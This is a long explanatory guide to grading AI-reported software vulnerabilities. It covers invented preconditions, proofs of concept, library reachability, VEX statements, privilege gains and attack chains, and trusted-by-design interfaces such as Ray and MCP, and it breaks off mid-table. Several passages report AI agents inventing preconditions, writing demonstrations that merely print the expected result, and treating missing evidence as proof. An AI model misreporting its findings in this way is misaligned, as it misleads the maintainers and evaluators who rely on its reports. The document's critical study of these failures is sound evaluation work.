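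According to the remaining report, an outsider could take the service down by exploiting an internal function that doesn't handle bytes that aren't valid text. The demonstration called the function directly, bypassing its usual safeguards, so the invented precondition is that an outsider could do the same. The function does lack an error check, but that would matter only if some public function passed bad bytes to it, and the reporter hadn't found one that did. Django's team rejects findings that depend on unsafe direct calls to internal functions.

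A precondition can be demanding and still be realistic, as with the many serious flaws that require a login. It is realistic if the attacker can bring it about or if it arises by accident on real systems, and Hellkamp asks reporters for evidence of one or the other. In his experience, AI systems invent preconditions most often when somebody explicitly asks them to find vulnerabilities in software that has no obvious ones. That is only one maintainer's impression, but it should worry evaluators, because they tend to give that instruction.

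### What a proof of concept proves

A proof of concept shows that the flaw occurs under the conditions of the test, but an attacker may be unable to create those conditions or may gain nothing by doing so.

*Can you just vibe vulnerabilities?* describes asking Claude to examine htmltree, a small Perl program, and report only flaws it had tested. Claude produced a working demonstration in which an attacker ran their own code. But the attacker had to control the setting that determines where Perl looks for modules, and anyone with that control can already choose what code the user's Perl programs load. When told to try harder, Claude demonstrated a way around a "security control". The manual showed that it wasn't one. Both demonstrations ran, but neither crossed a trust boundary. Newer models probably make this mistake less often, though a working demonstration still doesn't prove that a flaw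 crosses one.

Many demonstrations don't reach the application. Barsch and colleagues reviewed 18 demonstrations that AI agents had written to support a verdict that an application was affected. Thirteen tested only isolated pieces of code, two prepared an input without delivering it, and one printed the result it was meant to demonstrate. The other two were built to trigger the flaw in the application itself, but the agents had run only one of them.

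A flaw can still be real when the demonstration of it is worthless. *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (Davidson, 2025) describes a critical flaw that Davidson reported in React, software for building websites, which let an outsider run programs on the server. Supposed proofs of concept soon spread that worked only if a site's developers had deliberately exposed dangerous functions to visitors. The real flaw had no such precondition, and Davidson feared that people would test their servers with the fakes and wrongly conclude that the servers were safe. By 10 December 2025, the security firm VulnCheck had accepted 128 public exploits for the flaw and rejected 127. A grader who received one of the fakes should have rejected the demonstration and kept the finding open.

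### Library code

A library is code that other programs call, so an attacker can normally reach it only through one of those programs. Fuzzers test libraries with a *harness*, a small program that calls the library with generated input. If the harness calls the library incorrectly, the resulting crash may not be possible in any real application.

*FuzzAgent* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a misleading crash in libaom, a video library. A test harness reserved memory for one image format and then declared the image to be in another. The crash occurred deep inside the library and looked like a memory flaw there, but the harness had caused it. Lyu and colleagues also checked crashes that three earlier AI-based tools had labelled as library bugs, and found that between 94% and 99.7% were false. Their own system also inspects the program's data at the moment of the crash, but 26 of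 its 128 candidates were still wrong.

Misuse of a library can be hard to tell from a bug in it. *MASFuzzer* (2026), a paper on a similar tool, attributes 27 of 43 distinct crashes to misuse of the library, 17 of which violated its documentation. Lyu and colleagues dropped three findings because maintainers considered the behaviour normal under undocumented rules. In one, a file made the video library libvpx run out of memory, but the format allows images that large. Because such rules may be unwritten, a grader may have to ask the maintainers.

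A genuine library bug is a security risk only if an attacker can reach it. FuzzAgent found 21 bugs in libaom, and seven were reachable through the library's own command-line tools, using crafted files or command-line arguments. Lyu and colleagues treat this as evidence that the bugs matter in practice. This is convincing for the files, which often come from strangers, but less so for the arguments, which the person running the tool normally types. The other 14 might be reachable through another application that uses libaom, such as the Chromium browser.

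Barsch and colleagues call an application *affected* by a library flaw if the attacker controls a path from the application's attack surface to the faulty code and the program can reach the state that triggers the flaw. The web server nginx met both conditions in 2014 with Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that let anyone who could connect read parts of the server's memory. The database MongoDB includes an old version of the compression library Brotli with a known flaw, but by default it doesn't use Brotli for network messages, so an attacker on the network has no path to the flaw. The flaw could be a vulnerability if the database's owner turned Brotli on.

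An evaluator should grade a flaw found in a library against a named application, with its version and settings. If the reporter names no application, the evaluator can use the library's documented purpose instead. For example, people use video decoders on files from strangers, so the evaluator can fairly assume that an attacker controls the file, but not that the attacker controls the order in which the application calls the library's functions.

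### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis automates part of this check. A tool builds a *call graph*, a map of which functions call which others, and follows it from the program's entry points. If no route leads to the faulty function, the tool reports the flaw as unreachable.

Checking reachability can remove many false alarms. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) reports that a simple reachability analysis cut the vulnerabilities reported in 12 projects written in Go from 121 to 31. The analysis requires data on which function contains each flaw, which Go's vulnerability database records and most others don't. It also has to ignore a project's test code. *CAPE* (2026), a paper on ranking vulnerabilities, points out that tests import everything public and would make all of it look reachable.

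A path in the call graph doesn't prove that an attacker can use it. For example, MongoDB links in Brotli code that its default settings never select, and a call graph doesn't show this. In *VEX-Bench* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026), experts judged 75 cases in which a popular project depended on a library with a known flaw. The flaw affected the project in only 29.3% of cases. In 50.7% the faulty code was unreachable, and in the rest the project was unaffected because of its configuration, its environment or missing code. These judgements are hard even for people. When five annotators independently labelled the same 15 cases, their agreement was 0.667 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

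A flaw may be reachable even when static analysis finds no route to it. In *When Static Reachability Says No*, Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026) ran two Python programs to check the functions that their tool had marked as unreachable. In one program, 113 of the 123 "unreachable" functions ran, and in the other, 19 of 24 did. Python programs often store a function or class as a value and call it later, and the tool's call graph missed many of these links. Four missing links hid 50 of the 113 functions. The tool had also marked five security findings as unreachable, and all five were in functions that ran.

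These error rates don't apply to Python software in general, because the researchers deliberately chose programs on which the tool's call graph disagreed with one drawn by hand. A function that runs also may not receive any input from an attacker. Still, the result is a good reason not to discard a finding only because a tool found no route to the flaw.

AI agents can read settings and documentation as well as code, but their verdicts also need checking. In Barsch and colleagues' test, eight models working alone scored 56% to 67% on a measure where giving the same answer every time scores 50%. Most did worst on libraries with no known vulnerability, where they hedged or reported a flaw that wasn't there. The best model reached 82% after a panel of four AI judges reviewed its evidence and it tried again.

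### "Not affected" statements

Software suppliers use a format called VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) to publish their own judgments about whether an attacker can reach a flaw. A VEX statement records whether a known vulnerability affects a particular product. *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists five standard reasons for answering "not affected".

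| Justification | What the supplier asserts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Component not present | The product doesn't contain the component | A product with no Java code can't have the flaw in Log4j, a Java library |
| Vulnerable code not present | The component is there, but the faulty code isn't | The compiler removed the function |
| Vulnerable code not in execute path | The product never runs the faulty code | An application uses OpenSSL only for random numbers, so it never runs the Heartbleed code |
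| Vulnerable code cannot be controlled by adversary | The code may run, but an attacker can't influence it without another vulnerability | A logging function runs only during installation or after a hardware fault |
| Inline mitigations already exist | An attacker can influence the code, but a built-in protection blocks the attack | The program cleans the input before it reaches the flaw |

CISA has since archived the document, but suppliers still use such labels, as in Docker's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)*. An evaluator can also use them to record why a finding failed, since each can be checked separately. For example, checking "not in execute path" requires evidence about the program's execution paths, and checking "cannot be controlled by adversary" requires evidence about who supplies the input.

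A VEX statement is only its author's assertion, and can be as self-serving as an exclusion list. CISA excludes from scope chains that involve future or unknown flaws, and warns that an attacker may be able to divert a program from its usual path. A built-in protection counts only if neither attackers nor users can switch it off. The verdict can also change. Red Hat's *CVE-2016-9964* states that the Bottle redirect flaw affects none of the company's supported products, but adds that the assessment "may evolve".

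### Flaws that may become reachable later

The best argument against spending much effort on checking reach is that the result can become outdated. A developer may add a public feature that calls the faulty internal function, or an owner may turn on the unused compression method. Nobody is likely to reopen an old report when that happens, whereas fixing the flaw when it was first reported would have removed the danger.

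Fixing flaws is also getting easier. At the CVE Program's forum, Chris Nims of Capital One objected to long debates about exploitability. He said that people still reviewed the AI-generated fixes he discussed, but about 80% needed no changes. Other participants reported that the volume of findings was forcing them to fix first and evaluate later. Davidson advised website owners to patch if they couldn't tell whether the React flaw affected them.

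It is better to grade a flaw by whether an attacker can reach it in the version tested, because nearly every bug might become reachable later. It also helps to date the verdict and record what made the flaw unreachable, so that someone can check again when that changes.

### When to mark a finding undetermined

A grader should mark a finding undetermined when the evidence doesn't settle one of the four steps but more work realistically could. For example, a tool may have found no route to the flaw but nobody has run the program, or a library bug may be real but nobody has looked for an application that exposes it. The grader may also lack the hardware to reproduce the effect.

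In 37 of the 96 assessments that Barsch and colleagues reviewed, the AI agent treated missing evidence as evidence. Graders can mark such cases "undetermined", but they shouldn't use that verdict for findings with invented preconditions. Hellkamp's rule is that "if preconditions cannot be explained, they should not be assumed", so the symbolic-link and header reports fail. The internal-function report is undetermined until someone checks whether any public function passes bad bytes to the internal one.

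How to count undetermined findings depends on the purpose. Barsch and colleagues counted "potentially affected" as "affected" in their main results because a cautious analyst would act on a suspected threat. Doing the same when measuring what an AI system can find would reward vague reports, so the evaluator should leave undetermined findings out of the total and publish their number beside it. If 40 findings cross a boundary and 60 are undetermined, the true figure could be anywhere from 40 to 100.

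## Grading flaws that need a login or administrator rights

An attacker who can reach a flaw may still get nothing from it. To find out, the grader lists the rights the attacker has after using the flaw and crosses off the ones they had before:

Gain = Rights after − Rights before

The minus sign removes items from a list, as it does in Howard and colleagues' definition of a vulnerability. If the list is then empty, the flaw crosses no boundary. Otherwise, the grader checks the threat model to see whether the software was supposed to withhold what remains.

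"Rights before" must include everything the attacker could already do by ordinary means, even if they never do it. The settings-page bug therefore gives the tennis club's secretary no new rights. A visitor who fills in a sign-up form does gain rights, but the club intended to grant them. On the booking page, a member who starts with only their own phone number can get everyone else's, which the club promised to withhold.

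### Starting positions

The table below orders five starting positions from easiest to hardest to obtain. *Root* is the account with full control on Linux and similar systems.

| Starting position | Who can get there | A gain that would cross a boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous visitor | Anyone who can connect to the site | Seeing who booked a court |
| Anyone who can register | Anyone willing to fill in a form | Reading another member's phone number |
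| Invited user | People the club has approved | Cancelling another member's booking |
| Administrator | The secretary | Running programs on the rented machine |
| Root on the host | Staff of the hosting company | Nothing on this machine, though breaking into a different one would count |

Reports often describe a flaw as needing a login, which could mean any row but the first. If the club lets anybody register, an attacker can get a login in a minute, perhaps with a throwaway email address. The grader should then treat a flaw that needs a member's account as open to the public, with registration as one extra step. If the secretary approves each new member, the same flaw is open to a few hundred people, and an outsider would first have to fool the secretary or steal a password. The code is the same in both cases, so the threat model has to state how people get accounts. Paid services fall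 in between, since anyone with a credit card can get in.

The order of the rows also hides trust boundary crossings between people in the same row. Suppose thousands of firms keep their payroll on one online service, where every customer has a login. One customer reading another's salaries would be among the worst possible failures of that service. A grader who marks the flaw down because "the attacker must be authenticated" overlooks that the attacker's login entitles them only to their own firm's data.

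### An administrator who gains root

Palo Alto Networks sells firewalls, which filter the traffic entering and leaving a company's network. The firewalls run an operating system called PAN-OS, which administrators manage through a web page or a text console. Palo Alto Networks' *CVE-2026-0273 PAN-OS* describes a flaw that lets a logged-in administrator bypass the system's restrictions and run any command as root.

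The administrator can already change the firewall's settings. The flaw also gives them control of the underlying operating system. PAN-OS has restrictions meant to prevent this, so the flaw crosses a boundary.

The flaw should count, because Palo Alto Networks built restrictions on administrators and treats getting around them as a vulnerability. A firewall also usually belongs to an employer rather than to the person who logs in to it, and the employer may want to limit what each administrator can do. There is a decent objection that an administrator can already do a great deal of damage with the firewall's settings, and that the customer owns the device. Microsoft takes much the same view of Windows administrators and the kernel. The gain is smaller than the word "root" suggests, and few people are in a position to get it.

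Palo Alto Networks scored the flaw 6.1 out of 10, or medium, and suggested moderate urgency. The score would be 8.6 if it were not lowered because no attacks have been reported. If the customer lets only one machine connect to the management interface, the 6.1 falls to 5.7. The company rated the possible effect on the firewall's confidentiality, integrity and availability as high, the same rating it gave a flaw that lets someone without a login take control of the firewall. Only the rating for privileges required, also high, shows that this attacker must already be an administrator.

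The company credits Visa and its own staff with finding the flaw, so the case is useful for practising the comparison but is not evidence about AI.

Scores are a poor substitute for comparing what an attacker starts with and ends up with. Two other Palo Alto Networks advisories concern Broker VM, a virtual machine that connects a customer's network to the company's security service. In *CVE-2026-0276 Cortex XDR Broker VM*, a user logged in on the machine itself can act as root, and the flaw scores 1.1. In *CVE-2026-0304 Cortex XDR Broker VM*, a user with few rights can also become root, but only if they can intercept network traffic, and the flaw scores 4.8. The second attack requires more and gives the same root access, yet it scores higher, mainly because the company rated root's effect on the machine as low in the first advisory and high in the second.

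An attacker who starts with little access doesn't necessarily gain much by exploiting a flaw. The flaws in Palo Alto Networks' *CVE-2026-0279 PAN-OS* need no login but score only 1.3, because the company thinks they would expose or alter very little.

### Two flaws that attackers combined in 2024

In November 2024, Palo Alto Networks published advisories on two PAN-OS flaws that attackers were using together. One let an attacker without a login gain administrator rights, and the other let an administrator gain root access.

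| Flaw | Rights before | Rights after | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0012 | No account, but able to connect to the management web page | Administrator | 9.3, critical |
| CVE-2024-9474 | Administrator | Root | 6.9, medium |
| Both together | No account, but able to connect to the management web page | Root | None |

Palo Alto Networks' researchers discovered the first flaw while investigating attacks, according to the company's *CVE-2024-0012 PAN-OS*, which says an attacker could then exploit the second flaw. CISA added the first flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 18 November, according to CIRCL's copy of the CVE record, *PAN-OS* (2024).

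Palo Alto Networks' *CVE-2024-9474 PAN-OS* gives the second flaw a medium score on its own but assigns it the highest suggested urgency, because attackers were already exploiting it on firewalls whose management page was open to the internet. GCVE (2024), another vulnerability catalogue, includes CISA's assessment that the flaw's technical impact is total but that attackers can't automate the attack. CISA judged that they could automate attacks using the login bypass.

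An attacker gains the same thing from CVE-2024-9474 as from CVE-2026-0273, but the company rated the two flaws differently. In 2024 it counted only the harm to the firewall's integrity, while in 2026 it also counted the harm to confidentiality and availability. The rating also depends on the version of CVSS. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-9474* (2024) lists the flaw as 6.9 (medium) under version 4.0 but 7.2 (high) under version 3.

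Both attacks need a connection to the management page, which Palo Alto Networks advises customers to open only to trusted internal addresses. The company lowers the login bypass's score from 9.3 to 5.9 for customers who let only a single machine connect. Part of that reduction is reasonable, because far fewer people could attempt the attack. But the company also lowered its ratings for the effect on confidentiality and availability from high to none. Restricting who can connect doesn't change what a successful attacker gets, so a grader should record the attacker's starting position and gain independently.

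A grader who rejected every administrator-only flaw would have discarded half of a real attack. That is a good reason to keep such flaws on record, but a weaker reason to score them as if a stranger could use them, because the login bypass contributed more to the attack by giving strangers the firewall's controls. Exploiting an administrator-only flaw always requires administrator access, whether through a login bypass, a stolen password or a dishonest employee.

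### Credit for chains

A demonstrated chain counts as one finding, but evaluators also have to decide how to grade a flaw that could be part of a chain when nobody has demonstrated the rest. Suppose an evaluation awards one point per boundary crossing, the attacker is an outsider who can connect to the management page, and an AI system finds both 2024 flaws.

One option is to score each flaw alone. The login bypass earns a point, but the second flaw earns nothing because it requires administrator rights, which the outsider lacks. A grader who finds this unfair might assume, without saying so, that the attacker is already an administrator when scoring the second flaw. The system then gets two points for a single route to root. Neither total shows that an outsider can combine the flaws to take over the whole device.

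Scoring only demonstrated chains avoids this. The pair earns one point, for going from no account to root, and a flaw that needs no help counts as a chain with one step. This is the most accurate record of harm, but a system that found only the second flaw gets nothing, however difficult that flaw was to find. It would have earned a point if the software had also contained a login bypass that it could find. The method rewards skill at assembling working attacks as well as finding flaws, and the two skills may not improve together. It also gives evaluators a reason to have complete attacks built, which somebody then has to keep secure.

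The third method gives partial credit for a flaw that could be one step in a longer attack. The credit might be half a point, though that fraction is arbitrary. This recognises the work of finding the flaw, but nearly any bug could be a step in some imaginable attack. A system that files ten administrator-only flaws would collect five points without giving an outsider any access. The leaked-key report that Hellkamp received shows how easily a report can assume the first step.

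Partial credit is easier to defend if the flaw that supplies the missing access must be a specific one in the same version of the software. CVE-2024-9474 meets this condition on unpatched copies of PAN-OS 10.2, which also have the login bypass. It doesn't on PAN-OS 10.1, which Palo Alto Networks lists as affected by CVE-2024-9474 but not by the bypass, so a report that cited only "a known authentication bypass" would have been wrong about that version.

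A total score for harm is best based on demonstrated chains of flaws. The evaluator can list other flaws beside the total, for no points, with the rights an attacker has before and after using each one. The evaluator can then reconsider them if a login bypass appears. A score for skill should count each flaw in full, because a flaw is no easier to find when the rest of the chain is missing. If the testers supplied the first link in a chain, the evaluator should record this, because the AI system didn't find its own way in.

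Counting every chain can overstate the harm when several chains share a link. For example, one login bypass and five administrator-to-root flaws make five chains, each of which would pass as a demonstration. But all five give an attacker without a login the same root access, and fixing the bypass breaks them all, so for harm they count as one crossing with five routes.

### Bug bounty rules

Bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, often refuse to pay for flaws that need administrator rights. For example, WordPress, a program for running websites, lets administrators and editors of an ordinary site put scripts in the pages they publish, and its bounty programme has listed reports of this as out of scope. These users gain nothing, because they are already allowed to publish scripts. When one installation runs a network of sites, though, WordPress reserves this right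 for the network's administrator. An administrator of a single site who got a script past that restriction would gain an ability they were not given, so a rule excluding every flaw that needs "an administrator" would wrongly exclude this one.

A bug bounty programme might still reasonably exclude every flaw that needs administrator rights. It has a limited budget and a queue of reports to review, and if most administrator-only reports are worthless, refusing all of them saves more than it loses. An evaluator isn't paying for reports, so it has less reason to do this. A blanket exclusion would have rejected CVE-2024-9474, and it would underrate an AI system that is good at finding such flaws.

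A payment is better evidence than a refusal. A programme that pays has usually concluded that an attacker gains something from the flaw, but it may refuse a report simply because its rules exclude reports of that kind.

### Preconditions in Palo Alto Networks' AI-credited advisories

On 13 May 2026, Palo Alto Networks published its first monthly batch of advisories in which AI models produced most of the findings, according to its *Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026). The company's notice to Japanese partners, *Frontier AIモデル活用による脆弱性対応プロセス* (2026), lists 24 advisories and attributes the batch to AI models including Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

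The security blog flyingpenguin, which is scornful of the company's claims, checked the 24 advisories for preconditions. It found them in nine and presented them as a reason to be less impressed. The before-and-after comparison gives a more mixed result.

| Precondition | Advisories | Does the attacker gain anything? |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator account | 3 | Yes in one, unclear in two |
| Already on the victim's computer | 2 | Yes, higher rights on that computer |
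| Positioned between a device and the server it contacts | 3 | Probably |
| A cloud login service switched on | 1 | Yes, a way past the login |

Of the three administrator-only flaws, the clearest is in Palo Alto Networks' *CVE-2026-0261 PAN-OS*, where an administrator gains root, just as in CVE-2026-0273.

Another flaw, in Palo Alto Networks' *CVE-2026-0256 PAN-OS*, lets a malicious administrator store a script in the management web page, which then runs in the browser of whoever opens the page later. This may cross a trust boundary if that person has rights the first administrator lacks, but it probably doesn't if both have the same rights over the same things. The company's description isn't enough to tell which case applies, and its scores don't help much. It gave this flaw 4.4, but gave 1.1 to a flaw with almost the same description in Palo Alto Networks' *CVE-2026-0266 PAN-OS*.

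The remaining flaw allows an administrator to put arbitrary content into certain fields of Broker VM. It isn't obvious what anyone would gain from this. Palo Alto Networks' *CVE-2026-0238 Broker VM* describes the attacker as an administrator but rates the privileges required as low, so it's also unclear what access the attacker needs. The CVE record, as reproduced in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-0238* (2026), credits an internal penetration test (a staged attack on the company's own systems) and doesn't mention AI.

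The two flaws that require the attacker to already be on the computer are *local privilege escalations*, in which a user with some rights on a machine gains more. The Linux kernel's developers count flaws like these as vulnerabilities. Requiring existing access limits who can attack but doesn't reduce what they gain.

The three flaws that need an attacker in the middle involve certificates, which a program checks to confirm it has reached the genuine server. If the check fails, someone who controls the network in between, such as the operator of a public Wi-Fi hotspot, could pose as that server. The attacker needs a position on the network but no account. Certificate checks exist to stop an attacker in exactly that position, so it makes little sense to grade a finding lower for requiring it.

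An attacker needs no account to exploit the ninth flaw, CVE-2026-0265, but the customer must have turned on a cloud login service. According to Palo Alto Networks' *CVE-2026-0265 PAN-OS*, the flaw affects any login page that uses the service, although the risk is lower away from the management interface. flyingpenguin describes the precondition more narrowly, as having the service on a management interface that attackers can reach over the network, a setup the company has long advised against. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-0265* (2026) calls the vulnerable configuration "non-default but common". Palo Alto Networks' scores for the flaw range from 7.2 on an exposed management interface to 2.7 on other login pages, which may be why its web page lists the flaw as high severity and its email to customers listed it as low.

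So at least four of the nine cross a boundary, and the three certificate flaws probably do too. The breakdown also doesn't show that the other 15 advisories describe flaws that anyone could exploit. flyingpenguin's table marks five of them as needing no login and gives no starting position for the other ten, one of which is a bulletin passing on fixes to the Chromium browser.

This batch can't show whether AI systems report more administrator-only flaws than human researchers do. The company credited AI with most of the findings, but not all. In its advisories for the two PAN-OS flaws that need an administrator, it thanks its internal research teams but doesn't say how they found the flaws. For CVE-2026-0265, it thanks those teams and a researcher at the security firm Hacktron AI.

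## Grading flaws in interfaces that are trusted by design

Some interfaces give full control to anyone who can reach them. Their developers leave out logins and other checks on purpose, because they assume only trusted parties can reach the interface. Security engineers call such an interface *trusted by design*.

| Interface | What it lets people do | Whom the developers trust |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration file | Choose which programs the software starts | Anyone who can edit files on the machine |
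| Plugin (an add-on) | Run code inside the main program | The author of any plugin the owner installs |
| Internal cluster service | Run jobs on a group of linked machines | Everyone on the private network |
| Serialized model file (an AI model saved to disk) | In some formats, run code when a program loads the file | Whoever made the file |
| Developer tool | Inspect and control a running program | The developer at the computer |

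Maintainers often reject reports against these interfaces, usually with good reason. Suppose an AI system reports that anyone who edits the tennis club site's configuration file can make the site run any program. Only the hosting company's staff can edit the file, and they can already run any program on the machine, so they gain nothing.

Now suppose the settings page copies whatever the secretary types into the same file. The secretary, who isn't meant to run programs on the rented machine, can now do so. The file works exactly as before, but trusted people are no longer the only ones who can write to it.

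### Ray and the trusted network

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads a program's work over a cluster of machines. Many companies use it to train and run AI models. Engineers send programs to the cluster through a web dashboard and a job service that runs beside it. Neither had a login until late 2025.

In 2023, security researchers reported five flaws in Ray, and each received a CVE. Anyscale, which maintains Ray, fixed four of them. The fifth, CVE-2023-48022, was Ray's lack of a login, which Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) calls "not in our opinion a vulnerability, or even a bug".

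Anyscale reasoned that Ray is meant to run whatever code people send it. In its view, anyone who can reach the dashboard can already run programs, so a bug that gives them another way to do so adds no new capability. The company puts the security boundary outside the cluster and expects the owner to keep untrusted machines away. Ray's *Security* page gives the same instruction and warns that Ray doesn't isolate jobs on the same cluster from each other.

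Anyscale also feared that a login would give customers "the facade of security" and lead them to neglect the network around the cluster. The concern is fair, because anyone who gets past the login can run anything. The company conceded that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add a login later.

Anyscale and Bishop Fox, the security firm that reported the missing login, agreed about how Ray behaves but disagreed about where the attacker starts. Anyscale's comparison is correct for an engineer on the private network. But a stranger who finds a dashboard on the open internet starts with no rights and ends up controlling the cluster, and Bishop Fox was worried about that attacker. TechTarget quotes Bishop Fox consultant Berenice Flores Garcia, who warned that "unauthorized actors" could submit jobs and retrieve sensitive information.

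### Attacks on exposed Ray clusters

In March 2024, Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* reported that attackers had taken over hundreds of clusters. The attackers were mining cryptocurrency on the machines and could also obtain database passwords, AI models and access tokens for other services. Oligo sells software that monitors running programs, so it had a commercial interest in publicising a flaw that code scanners miss, but its evidence was fairly direct because the clusters' job histories contained the attackers' commands.

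MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, dates the start of the campaign to September 2023. Oligo inferred that date from when one of the attackers' servers began accepting connections. If the date is right, the attacks started before the CVE was public.

The owners of these clusters had ignored Ray's instructions, but according to Oligo, many ready-made deployment templates could expose the dashboard to the internet, and Ray's official guide for Kubernetes, a system for managing clusters, encouraged people to expose it. The dispute also kept some owners from learning about the problem. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, is labeled "Disputed", and many scanners skip entries with that label.

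In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) described a second campaign and counted over 200,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of Oligo's first report. Some were decoys set up to attract attackers, and the researchers confirmed only a portion of the rest as vulnerable or compromised. An internet scan also misses clusters on private networks, so the share of owners who broke Ray's rule is unknown. Lumelsky and Elbaz, who work for Oligo, wrote that the attackers "just used Ray's features as designed", which is close to what Anyscale had been saying.

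That same month, Anyscale added a login based on a secret token. Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, called it "a missing layer" in Ray's security, but Anyscale left it off by default. VulnCheck assigned a new CVE to that default setting on 26 November and withdrew it on 2 December. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), the CVE was withdrawn because the setting was not a valid vulnerability under "the vendor's product security model" and because the new CVE conflicted with the 2023 one. The 2023 CVE is still in the catalogue, marked as disputed, so the CVE Program's records support both sides of the argument.

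Anyscale did accept a different report about the same interface. If a developer running Ray on a laptop opened a malicious web page, the page's author could run commands on the laptop. Ray had a check meant to keep web pages out, but it failed. According to *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026), Anyscale fixed the flaw in November 2025, and CISA added it to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 17 August 2026. This flaw crosses a trust boundary even if one accepts everything Anyscale said in 2023, because a web page's author was never one of the trusted parties.

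### Three questions about a claim of trust

If an attacker bypasses a guard, as in the laptop case, the grader can treat the flaw like any other. If the developers left the interface unguarded because they trust everyone who can reach it, the grader should ask three questions.

1. Did the developers document the assumption before anyone reported the flaw?
2. Do the default settings honour it?
3. Do real deployments break it?

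Documentation matters because it tells owners that they need to protect the interface, and because it prevents a vendor from inventing an exclusion after receiving an embarrassing report. But most people install software without reading all of its documentation, so the default settings have more influence on who can reach the interface. The third question covers cases where the developers documented the interface and chose safe defaults, but many owners still expose it.

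| Documented? | Defaults honour it? | Deployments break it? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Either | Ignore the claim of trust and grade the flaw as usual |
| Yes | No | Either | Vulnerability in the default configuration |
| Yes | Yes | Often | Vulnerability only in the deployments that break the assumption, listed outside the main total |
| Yes | Yes | Rarely | No boundary crossing |

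"Often" needs a definition before grading starts. A sensible minimum would be recorded attacks on many separate owners, since someone will always have put an internal service on the internet by mistake.

CVE-2023-48022 belongs in the second row. Anyscale documented its assumption, but Ray had no login and common templates left the dashboard open. No setting in Ray can control a customer's firewall, but Anyscale could have required a password, and it has since decided to do roughly that. According to Ray's guide to token authentication, the login is on by default for local clusters from version 2.59 and for all clusters from 2.61. Owners who don't want a login have to switch it off on every machine, according to Ray's documentation for 2.61.

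A missing login on a 2.61 cluster would therefore move to the third row, because the owner must have turned the login off. A flaw that let somebody in without the token would be an ordinary vulnerability. One engineer interfering with another's job would still not cross a boundary, since Ray's developers have never promised to separate them.

The platform Ray runs on can also change the grade. Red Hat's *Implementing best practices* describes a version of the company's AI platform that puts Ray clusters in a controlled network by default. That default satisfies Anyscale's assumption, even if Ray itself has no login.

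HashiCorp's connector between AI applications and Vault, its program for storing passwords and keys, comes closer to the last row. HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server* recommends running the connector only on the user's own computer, and by default the connector communicates with a program on the same machine. A report of an attack by a stranger on the network would depend on the owner having changed that setup.

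All of these grades measure harm, not the skill needed to find the flaw. An AI system that reported Ray's missing login would have shown almost no skill, since Ray's documentation states that anyone with access can run code.

### Malicious file-system images

A file-system image is a copy of everything on a disk or USB stick, including the records of where each file is stored. When a computer *mounts* the image to open it, the kernel reads those records with full privileges. A bug in the code that reads them could let whoever prepared the image crash the machine or, at worst, take control of it.

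The Linux kernel's developers don't count such bugs as vulnerabilities because they consider mounting a disk a privileged operation, which makes the administrator responsible for choosing what to mount. They also write each driver (the code that handles one kind of device or file system) to a specification, and treat its misbehaviour on media that violate the specification as an ordinary bug. They make an exception for drivers documented as hardened against hostile input. They also exclude problems that a consistency check would have caught before mounting.

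This is persuasive on a server. The kernel's defaults fit the assumption, since ordinary users can't mount disks, even inside a user namespace. If an administrator chooses to mount a stranger's disk image, the kernel can't determine whether that choice was sound.

Many Linux desktops, however, let any logged-in user plug in a USB stick and open it without an administrator's password, because a background service with the necessary rights mounts it for them. The administrator never sees the stick. The attacker is whoever prepared it, perhaps weeks earlier and in another country, so dismissing the flaw because it needs physical access would also be odd. The consistency check helps only if something runs it before the stick is mounted.

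The kernel's developers answer that distributions (the organisations that package Linux for users) have their own threat models and settings. This division of work is reasonable, because making every file-system driver safe against hostile images would take enormous effort, and hardly anyone uses some of the formats. The distribution also chose to mount USB sticks automatically, and it could turn that off or limit it to a few well-tested formats. Desktop users are still in an awkward position, because whoever made that choice may not be able to repair the driver.

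Evaluators testing the kernel with its own defaults should not count these bugs as vulnerabilities, but those testing a particular desktop distribution should count a bug if the distribution mounts that kind of image by default for ordinary users, because that setting breaks the kernel's assumption. This argument for counting the bug relies on how desktops handle removable media, which is weaker evidence of harm than the attacks on Ray.

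### Commands in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic created, is a standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. Often, the application starts a tool as a program on the same computer by running a command from the application's configuration. Anyone who can write that configuration can therefore run commands on the machine.

In 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* called this a critical flaw at the core of MCP. The firm asked Anthropic to restrict the commands in its official toolkits, so that every product built on them would inherit the protection. Anthropic declined. OX says that Anthropic considers the design a secure default and makes developers responsible for cleaning their input, but according to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, the only word from Anthropic on the record is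 "expected". bdtechtalks's *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)* reports that LangChain and Microsoft also replied that the behaviour was by design. It gives flexibility as the main reason, since a universal standard is less useful if it limits which programs developers can start.

The Model Context Protocol's security policy documents part of the project's assumption. It states that a malicious tool "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run" and that the local connection "is not a sandbox". This covers what the application and the tool may do to each other once somebody has chosen to run them, but not whether the person who chose the command was trusted. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server*, an addition to the standard proposed by the project's own contributors, warns that applications with one-click installation can run commands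 that the user has never reviewed.

The answers to the second and third questions vary by product, so it makes sense to grade each one separately, as with library code. OX's advisory lists ten products. In these four, the attacker always gains the ability to run commands on the machine, but the starting positions differ.

| Product | Attacker's starting position | Does the attacker cross a boundary? |
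|---|---|---|
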